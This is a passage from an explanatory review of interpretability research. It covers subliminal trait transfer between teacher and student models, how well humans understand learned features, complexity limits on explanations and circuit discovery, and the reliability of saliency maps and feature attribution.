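Early results suggested that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student models to share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small language models that differ in known ways. They compared each student with control students trained on number lists from a teacher without a preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the preferred animal, and how large the increase was among those students.

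| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared start, but it is then usually very small. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar result for a practical skill, counting letters. A teacher that was very good at this wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model improved at counting letters by 17 percentage points, and by 32 points in a modified set-up. A student with a different base model did not improve.

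Tang and colleagues also traced part of the signal to how often the teacher used each number in the lists. They generated random lists that preserved only these frequencies. In three small Pythia models, the new lists retained 40–92% of the transfer, compared with 5–36% in the OLMo models. Someone who counted the numbers could have detected this part of the signal, but the counts would not have revealed that the teacher preferred elephants. In other models, the order of the numbers matters more. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal.

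Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to adapters like the one described above, because it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. However, Tang's team observed it with full fine-tuning, as did Feng and colleagues, who found that it then needs far more data. Nief and colleagues also found that the student's instructions matter. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instruction as in fine-tuning, but in 13% without it. The original model's rate was 9%.

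It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in preference experiments always liked the animal being tested. The student may therefore have picked up, for example, the concept of an owl without the preference, because a model that is more inclined to mention owls will also name one as its favourite.

### Internal features without human names

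Even when people can see a signal, a network may represent it in a way they find hard to describe. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people understand the internal features of six vision models. Two were supervised models, trained on images with class labels. The other four were foundation models, trained on very large collections of images, either with captions (CLIP and SigLIP) or without text (DINOv2 and DINOv3).

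The team used sparse autoencoders to extract features and selected those that mattered most for classifying a common set of 559 images. For each feature, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it as much as possible. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

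| Model | Location score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People understood the features of all four foundation models less well than those of ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. Their confidence did not track their accuracy. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest location score and the least agreement between descriptions. A researcher's confidence about what a feature represents, after looking at its top images, is therefore weak evidence that the interpretation is right.

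Colin and colleagues suggest that some of foundation models' ability may come from "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. Their data give this only limited support. In every model, the typical feature scored well above chance, so people understood something about most features. Models' performance on three vision tasks did not correlate significantly with how well people understood them, although six models are too few to rule out a correlation. The best predictor of understanding was how concentrated a feature was in one part of the image, and people may struggle with a diffuse feature simply because it is hard to point to.

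The features also depend on the autoencoder that extracted them. When the team trained a second autoencoder on each model, only 50–84% of the original features had a close match among the new ones, although restricting the analysis to the matched features changed the scores little.

Researchers disagree about how closely we should expect a model's features to match human concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many kinds of minds and models converge on similar concepts. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, contrast this with the view that there is no principled reason for the features that sparse autoencoders extract to be interpretable, and that larger models might even have less interpretable ones.

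### Whether models have concepts that people lack

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) go further, proposing that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call these xeno-representations. Researchers might be able to locate such a representation, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, but still be unable to say what it represents.

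Part of their case is a counting argument. They define a property as any set of internal states. A description is a finite string of symbols, and there are only as many finite strings as there are whole numbers. If a network had infinitely many possible states, then by Cantor's theorem there would be more sets of states than finite strings, so some properties would have no description.

Real networks have finitely many states, so every property can in principle be described by listing the states that have it, but most of these descriptions are impractically long. Ten neurons that can each be on or off have 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are fewer than 10²⁹⁶ texts of up to 200 characters, so almost none of the properties can have a description that short.

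This is correct, but it isn't specific to neural networks. Ten light switches also have 1,024 states and just as many properties without a short description, and this doesn't give them concepts that humans lack. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that play no role in how the system works. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and count something as a representation only if it consistently tracks some regularity and affects what the model computes. They leave it to experiments to determine whether any such representation lacks a human counterpart.

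That empirical claim is untested. The paper's examples are hypothetical, such as a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch in a computer program. One objection is that interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts. The team reasonably replies that many interpretability methods start from a concept people already have, such as refusal or sentiment, and search for it in the model, so they would rarely find anything else.

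Pierucci and colleagues propose looking instead for internal structures that recur across contexts and have reproducible effects, but for which every attempted label is weak or unstable. Such a search could find good candidates, but it could hardly prove that no human concept fits, because people may not have thought of the right label yet.

People can also learn new concepts. Russian speakers routinely distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*), and English speakers can learn to do the same. Doctors have learned some of the retinal differences between men and women. So a representation that has no human name today may have one in ten years. Pierucci and colleagues allow for this by including partial translation and, where possible, eventual understanding among the goals of their programme. The claim that no adequate human concept exists is much weaker than the claim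 that people could never learn one, and the counting argument establishes neither for the representations that models use.

People might still be able to learn distinctions that they cannot perceive directly. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, which record chemicals as the combined response of many gas sensors. Models trained on those recordings may make distinctions that match no human smell. People cannot perceive X-rays either, but radiologists learned to read them once a machine had turned them into pictures. Whether people could learn a model's internal distinctions in a similar way probably depends on how compactly someone can express them.

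## How large, and how hard to compute, an explanation can be

Suppose a model reads 20 bits, each 0 or 1, and answers "odd" if an odd number of them are 1 and "even" otherwise. One sentence completely describes this function, which computer scientists call parity. But the smallest set of bits that settles a particular answer is all 20, because any one bit can still change the answer when the other 19 are known.

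The same rule has very different lengths in other formats:

| Format | Length for 20 bits |
|---|---|
| A sentence containing the word "odd" | 1 sentence |
| A flowchart whose branches can rejoin | 39 questions |
| A neural network with one layer of 20 neurons | 440 numbers |
| A list of all combinations that give "odd" | 524,288 combinations |
| A decision tree (a flowchart whose branches never rejoin) | 1,048,575 questions |

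The first flowchart is short because it needs only two branches at each step, one for an odd count so far and one for an even count. The list and the tree cannot represent this, so they cover the combinations separately.

The length of an explanation therefore depends on the vocabulary available for writing it and on what the reader already knows. Someone who had never heard of odd numbers would need another sentence or two explaining them, but only once. They could then understand the parity of 20,000 bits as easily as that of 20. A claim that a model has no short explanation means little until someone specifies the vocabulary.

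### Descriptions shorter than the model

One way to reduce the dependence on vocabulary is to measure a function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any description shorter than the shortest program for a model must differ from the model on at least one input.

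To prove this, suppose the description agreed with the model on every input. The two would be the same function, so a program for the description would also be a program for the model. But that program would be shorter than the shortest program for the model, which is impossible. The result is a formal version of Rudin's point that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model.

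The limit is weaker than it may sound, partly because it concerns the shortest program, not the network itself. The parity network in the table has 440 numbers, but one sentence is enough to reproduce its answers without error. A network's weights, plus a few lines of code to run them, give an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity. No general procedure can calculate the true value, so nobody knows how far below that bound a given network's complexity is.

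The theorem also does not determine how many inputs the description gets wrong. Suppose someone changes the parity model to give the opposite answer on 1,000 combinations picked at random. Its shortest program must now specify those exceptions, which takes about 11,500 bits. The original sentence is much shorter and still matches the changed model's answer on 99.9% of combinations.

How much the errors matter depends on which inputs they affect and how often those inputs occur. The 1,000 exceptions might be the cases people care about most, or they might never come up. Rao also argues that a description simpler than the model must have some average error on the inputs that occur in practice, but this doesn't follow, because if none of the exceptions occurs, the one-sentence description is always right in practice.

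Some functions have no good short description. If a coin toss decides the answer for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 bits, there is no pattern to describe. Rao argues that for nearly all such functions, every description up to almost the length of the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof supports this only for descriptions up to about 18% of the table's length, which is still around 190,000 bits. Trained models that work are different, because nobody could predict new coin tosses from old ones. A model that does well on new patients must have captured some pattern, though that pattern may take a long description.

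Rao also concludes that the length of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs for smooth functions, whose output changes only a little when the input changes a little. His proof divides the space of inputs into a grid and lists one value per cell. With ten divisions per input, three inputs require 1,000 values and twenty require 10²⁰. But a particular smooth function may have a much shorter explanation. The earlier sum over 10,000 faint pixels is smooth, and a list of 10,000 plus and minus signs describes it fully.

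### The smallest set of inputs that settles an answer

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it can take too long. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for a kind of explanation called a sufficient reason. This is a set of input features whose current values guarantee the model's answer, whatever values the other features take.

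For example, the patient described earlier had a qSOFA score of 2, for fast breathing and low blood pressure. These two signs together are a sufficient reason for the high-risk result, because the patient's mental state can't bring the score below 2. A patient with all three danger signs has three sufficient reasons of this size, one for each pair of signs.

A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature from it would mean the rest no longer guarantees the model's answer. A minimal reason isn't always the smallest one. Suppose a model outputs yes if A is true or if B and C are both true, and in this case all three are true. B and C together are a minimal reason, since neither is enough alone, but A is a smaller one.

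Barceló and colleagues worked out how the time needed to answer such questions grows with the size of the model. They used standard classes from complexity theory:

- For a polynomial-time problem, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square. Computers can usually handle such problems.
- For an NP-complete problem, checking a proposed solution is quick, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case.
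- For a coNP-complete problem, one counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no, but there is no known quick way to confirm a yes.
- A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly.
- A #P-complete problem asks how many solutions there are, which is at least as hard as asking whether there is one.

The table gives their results for models with yes/no inputs. The hard entries depend on assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

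| Question about one answer | Decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

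A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. To find its smallest sufficient reason, a program can rank the features by how strongly each supports the current answer, then select them in that order until the remaining features can't change the answer. This doesn't work for a multilayer network, where the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. If 300 yes/no features are free to vary, there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many for a program to check.

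The hardness proofs for networks use the fact that neurons can compute logical operations. A neuron that computes max(0, 1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it acts as NOT. One that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it acts as AND. Enough of these neurons can form a network that outputs 1 exactly when its input solves a given logic puzzle. Confirming that this network outputs 0 for every input amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

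These results measure time relative to the size of the model, so the advantage they seem to give decision trees over networks may not hold when the tree is much larger. A tree for the parity of 20 bits has more than a million questions, while the network has 440 numbers. A polynomial-time method could therefore take longer on the tree than a non-polynomial-time method takes on the network. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability, and in their results, whether trees or linear models are easier to explain depends on the question.

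#### Accepting a probable answer

Surprisingly, an explanation can be harder to compute when its features only have to make the answer likely rather than certain. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes this result for decision trees. Finding a minimal sufficient reason takes polynomial time, but finding a minimal set of features that fixes the answer with, say, 95% probability is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

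Fixing another feature can make the model's answer less certain. Suppose a model outputs yes if A or B is true, and in the input A is false and B is true. If nothing is fixed and each feature is equally likely to be true or false, the model outputs yes 75% of the time. Fixing A at its actual value lowers this to 50%. A program therefore can't drop features one by one and stop when the probability gets too low, because dropping more might raise it again. Using probability doesn't help with parity either, because the chance that the number of 1s is odd stays at 50% until all 20 bits are known.

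Bassan and colleagues found an easier problem by averaging over a fixed dataset instead of explaining one answer. Finding a minimal set of features that settles the model's answers with a chosen average probability takes only polynomial time, even for a neural network. But the guarantee covers only that dataset. Three pixels with 256 grey levels each have about 17 million possible combinations, which could be enough to single out nearly every picture in a collection of 10,000. Those pixels would then settle the answers because few pictures share the same values, regardless of how the network uses them.

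### Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Researchers who look inside networks often search for circuits, small subnetworks that account for a behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard this search is. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when the other neurons are removed.

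Finding a sufficient circuit with at most a given number of neurons is NP-complete for a single input. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem stays hard even if the number of layers is limited or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. Finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also hard, as is finding the neurons that all sufficient circuits share.

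A weaker but feasible goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. If neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, some removal must break the network, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. A program can find the circuit just before such a break by testing the halfway point, keeping whichever half contains a change from working to broken, and repeating. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests.

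Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how much weaker this is with a tiny network that has two input bits, x₁ and x₂. It has six parts, and its output is the parity of their values. Part 1 computes x₂. Parts 2 and 3 each compute x₁, parts 4 and 5 each compute the parity of x₁ and x₂, and part 6 always gives 0. Most of this cancels out, so the whole network just returns x₂. Four different circuits do the same:

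| Parts in the circuit | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit |
| 1, 2, 3 | Removing any one part breaks it |
| 2, 4 | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it |
| 1 | No smaller circuit works |

The circuit of parts 1, 2 and 3 looks minimal when parts are removed one at a time, but removing parts 2 and 3 together leaves a working circuit. The last two circuits are both correct and have no part in common, so more than one explanation can meet even a strong guarantee of minimality.

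This trap exists because adding a part to a working circuit can break it. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding parts never breaks a working circuit, removing parts one at a time always ends in a circuit from which nothing more can be removed without breaking it. They also give conditions on the test for a working circuit that ensure this.

### Worst cases and real networks

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that, assuming the usual conjectures, no fast method works for every network. The networks in the proofs encode difficult puzzles, and a network trained on X-rays may be much easier to explain. Even for the parity network, anyone can state a smallest sufficient reason without a search.

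Researchers can solve some of these problems in practice. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports the smallest sufficient reasons for trees that recognise the handwritten digit 1, although the general problem is NP-complete. For neural networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a method that starts with a much smaller, simplified network and adds detail only where necessary. Its reasons are provably sufficient and minimal for the original network, but each one still requires many slow checks. Adolfi and colleagues note that their NP-complete problems can be translated into logic puzzles, for which good solvers exist.

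Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic about trained networks in general. They think the evidence so far is against real networks having a structure that makes ideal circuits easy to find. A popular automated method removes components one at a time if doing so has little effect on behaviour. Because the method is fast, it probably can't solve the hard problems, and they think it mostly finds quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts and stop matching the model on inputs other than those used to find them. This is plausible, but a worst-case proof can't show why a method failed on a particular network.

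A circuit that explains a model's behaviour on some inputs may not hold for slightly different ones. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites experiments in which the circuit for a behaviour changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. Hadad and colleagues tested circuits in small image networks over whole ranges of slightly altered images. An ordinary method, which checks only sample images, took less than a second per circuit, but its circuits matched the network throughout the range in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The team's own method removes part of the network only after proving that what remains will still match throughout the range. Its circuits were only slightly larger and matched in 100% of cases, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to compute. The proofs cover only small changes to chosen images, and current proof tools cannot handle the largest models.

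### Counting the connections in a tiny language model

A more direct way to measure the length of a complete explanation is to write one for a very small model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* for a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

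To get more meaningful units, the team first replaced most of the layer with a transcoder. A transcoder is a network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, that imitates a layer's computation using a dictionary of features, in this case 4,096. The team then calculated a "virtual weight" for each direct connection between units, such as from a token to a feature or from a feature to a possible next token. There were about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

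Many of these connections serve no purpose. In the original model they all pass through a shared list of 256 numbers, so they overlap (another case of superposition) and interfere with one another. For example, to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can only make the predictions worse, but other connections outweigh it, so it does little harm.

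To separate useful connections from interference, Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the loss. A weight's size was a poor guide to either. For one feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights pointed to tokens in Arabic script. The most effective weights, however, were nearly all helpful.

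The team then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. An increase of 0.01 nats lowers the probability that the model gives to the correct next token by about 1% on average.

| Virtual weights kept | Number | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 331 million | none |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | large |

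Seventy percent of the virtual weights contribute almost nothing, but the rest still far outnumber the model's parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, and tens of percent were still clearly helpful after allowing for statistical error. That implies tens of millions of helpful virtual weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

Someone could study only the most helpful virtual weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that the top 2.43%, about 8 million weights, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, although this ignores how weights act in combination. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 11 years of full-time work, even for this tiny model. Language models could describe each weight, but a person would still have millions of descriptions to read.

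### What a better basis could change

The 331 million virtual weights describe the model in one vocabulary, chosen by the team. The list of 524,288 combinations is also a correct description of parity, but its length is a poor guide to how simple the rule is. Similarly, Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would make the list of weights much shorter, but they think a better basis (a different set of units for describing the model) might.

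They suggest, for example, that tokens that end words might lead to tokens that begin new ones. If there were 1,000 tokens of each kind, describing this pattern token by token would take a million connections. With one feature for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it would take 2,000 statements assigning tokens to groups, plus one connection between the groups.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for better units in the weights themselves. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original matrices. Each piece measures how far an activation lies along one direction and outputs a proportional amount along another. Training favours pieces that are rarely needed. It also searches for the combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal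 would do the most damage, so that a piece isn't counted as unnecessary only because the right combination wasn't tested.

The method produced only about 10,000 pieces, and many are active in recognisable contexts. One responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ":(", and the team edited it by hand so that the model completes every emoticon with an "o", as a shocked face. Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the team work, argues in its *Paper Summary* that such results count against the view that a language model's parameters are "irreducibly, impenetrably complex". It expects larger models to require further changes to the method.

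The edit is good evidence that this piece does what its label suggests. But the count of 10,000 pieces isn't comparable to the count of 331 million connections, because each piece consists of two long lists of numbers, and a full account of the model would also have to cover how the pieces affect one another. Turner and colleagues expect connections between such pieces to show the same sort of interference. Bushnaq and colleagues have traced the connections behind individual predictions, such as "her" in "the princess lost her crown", but 10,000 pieces form about 50 million possible pairs, so a complete account could be very long even if people understood every piece.

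## Why heatmaps and importance scores leave the question open

Most people who want to know why a model made a prediction use a tool that scores each part of the input by how much it mattered, and few try to write out the model's whole computation. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) reports that researchers in medical imaging mostly explain single predictions, with methods they apply after training. Many of these methods produce a saliency map, a heatmap showing which parts of an image most affect the output.

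### Gradient maps

The simplest saliency map shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If S(x) is the model's score for a class, given an image x, the value for pixel i is the slope

∂S/∂xᵢ

A computer can calculate all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slopes are the weights w₁ and w₂. In the earlier example of 10,000 faint pixels, the slope is +1 for every pixel that the disease brightens and −1 for the rest. Researchers often colour a map by the size of the slopes and ignore the sign, which here gives a uniform grey square. If they include the signs, the map shows the same scattered pattern for every patient, sick or healthy.

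Slopes can also miss features that matter. Suppose a model outputs x when x is below 1, and 1 for anything higher. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline input b, such as a black image, to the actual input:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ between b and x

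Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In machine learning, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the others have baseline values. With p features, the score of feature j is

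φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of features in it. The second bracket is the change in output when j joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The score is therefore the average change that j makes when the features switch from baseline to actual values one at a time, in random order.

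The qSOFA rule outputs 1 for high risk (at least two danger signs) and 0 otherwise. In this example, the baseline patient has no danger signs, and the patient being scored has fast breathing and low blood pressure but is fully alert. When these two signs are added to the baseline one at a time, the second changes the output from 0 to 1. Each sign comes second in half of the possible orders, so each scores 0.5. Alertness scores 0 because it never changes the output.

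Twenty features can form about a million different sets, and the pixels in an image can form far too many to go through. SHAP, the best-known software for calculating Shapley values, therefore estimates them for images by blocking out groups of pixels.

### Where the model looked, and what it found there

Even an accurate map shows only which parts of the image the output is sensitive to. The retinal maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, but the network could have been using the disc's size, its colour or the vessels that cross it. A counterfactual image, altered so that the classifier's output changes, can show more about which features the classifier uses.

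In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much people learn from a heatmap that is known to be correct. They generated random wavy curves and added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place, which a correct heatmap would highlight. The 200 participants believed they were seeing an AI's decisions, but the team used the true class as the AI's answer so that they would know what a correct heatmap should show. Three of the four groups saw heatmaps that the team had shifted sideways. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

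| Overlap of the map with the peak or valley | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Some curves were ambiguous even for someone who knew the rule, so a perfect score may have been impossible. But the rule was very simple, and only about a quarter of the participants who saw fully correct maps could name it. Of the 23 people in that group who predicted at least 80% of the answers, 11 gave the wrong rule or none.

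### Maps that barely change when the weights do

For a real network, nobody has a correct map to compare a heatmap with. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more modest check. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning.

They did this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

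Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, and so did the coarser maps that Grad-CAM makes from the slopes at a late layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps however many layers the team scrambled. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

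As the team scrambled the network's layers, the signs of the integrated gradients scores soon lost any relation to the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the map after several blocks of layers had been scrambled. The method multiplies slopes by pixel values, which copies some of the picture into the map. A map that traces the bird therefore looks convincing whether or not the network has learned anything about birds.

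*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the checks depend on which images researchers use. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. So failing the original check doesn't prove that a method is useless. Passing it is only weak evidence that a method works, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still be misleading.

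### When scores do no better than guessing

A feature with an importance score of zero can still affect the output, and increasing a feature with a positive score may not raise it, although people often assume otherwise. Under the qSOFA rule, when a patient has all three danger signs, each sign gets a Shapley value of 1/3, but removing any one leaves the result at high risk. When a patient's only danger sign is fast breathing, every sign gets a score of zero, but a drop in blood pressure would change the result.

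Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such failures are general. Their theorem covers every scoring method with two properties, which Shapley values and integrated gradients both have:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

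Suppose two models each take one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. Model A outputs half of its input. Model B outputs its input t up to 1.5 and 3 − t above that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so by completeness the input gets a score of 1 in both. But raising the input slightly would raise A's output and lower B's. The score depends on the outputs at the two endpoints, so it doesn't show how the output changes near the actual input.

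Now suppose someone uses a score to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour near the input, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Let the specificity be the chance of accepting the first claim when it is true, and the sensitivity the chance of accepting the second when that is true, each for the least favourable model. Then, whatever rule the person uses to interpret the score,

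sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range in question. Second, the possible models must include ones that combine any given behavior near the input with freely chosen straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to meet the second condition.

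The theorem does not apply to every question or model. Plain gradients reliably show the effect of a small enough change, as they do for models A and B, whose slopes are 0.5 and −1. If the model is linear, all the common methods work. Anyone who can run the model can also change the feature and see how the output changes. If the output cannot change faster than the input, five random trials are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, that a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. For ten features together, this takes about 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

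The theorem concerns the least favourable model, and scores might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether scores revealed which way a feature pushed the output, and whether the output was sensitive to it. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh because it concerned single pixels, and most people who look at a heatmap care about whole regions.

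### Equally good models with different scores

A second obstacle remains even when the scores describe a model correctly. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data. Three models that predict identically can then get different scores. With a baseline of (0, 0), Shapley values and integrated gradients both give:

| Model | Output for (1, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
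| f = x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f = x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row correctly describes its own model. Someone with access to the model could tell which row applies by entering unequal values for x₁ and x₂. But the data fit all the models equally well, so the model that training produces may depend on its random starting weights. A researcher who has only the first model might conclude that x₁ is the signal and x₂ is irrelevant.

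Neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are rarely identical but often very similar, so a milder version of this problem affects most heatmaps. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning it ranks every pair. In the example, a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second, so a stable ranking must either be wrong about one model or leave the two features tied.

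In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. One of his examples was choosing 5 variables out of 30 for a prediction formula, which can be done in 142,506 ways. Many of those choices can predict almost equally well but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter.

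### Several mechanisms for one fixed network

Researchers who study a single trained network don't have to choose between models, and they can examine its internals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this leaves only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the parity of two bits, A and B. Even this function can be computed in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

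Because the network was small, the team could try every circuit in it. They found 85 that computed parity perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways. When the team repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but still left more than one explanation.

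Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it inside the network. They copy part of the network's internal state from one input to another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This test requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They even got a perfect match between an algorithm for a grammatical task and untrained language models with random weights.

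Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly. That assumption seems reasonable for now, because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small networks trained on artificial tasks do contain some.

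Larger networks also have competing circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2, an early language model, for circuits that choose the right name to complete a sentence, and penalised overlap with circuits already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each got every answer right but shared only 96 connections. But the search could choose from over 30,000 connections, so it may partly have assembled circuits that work alone rather than found ones the full model relies on.

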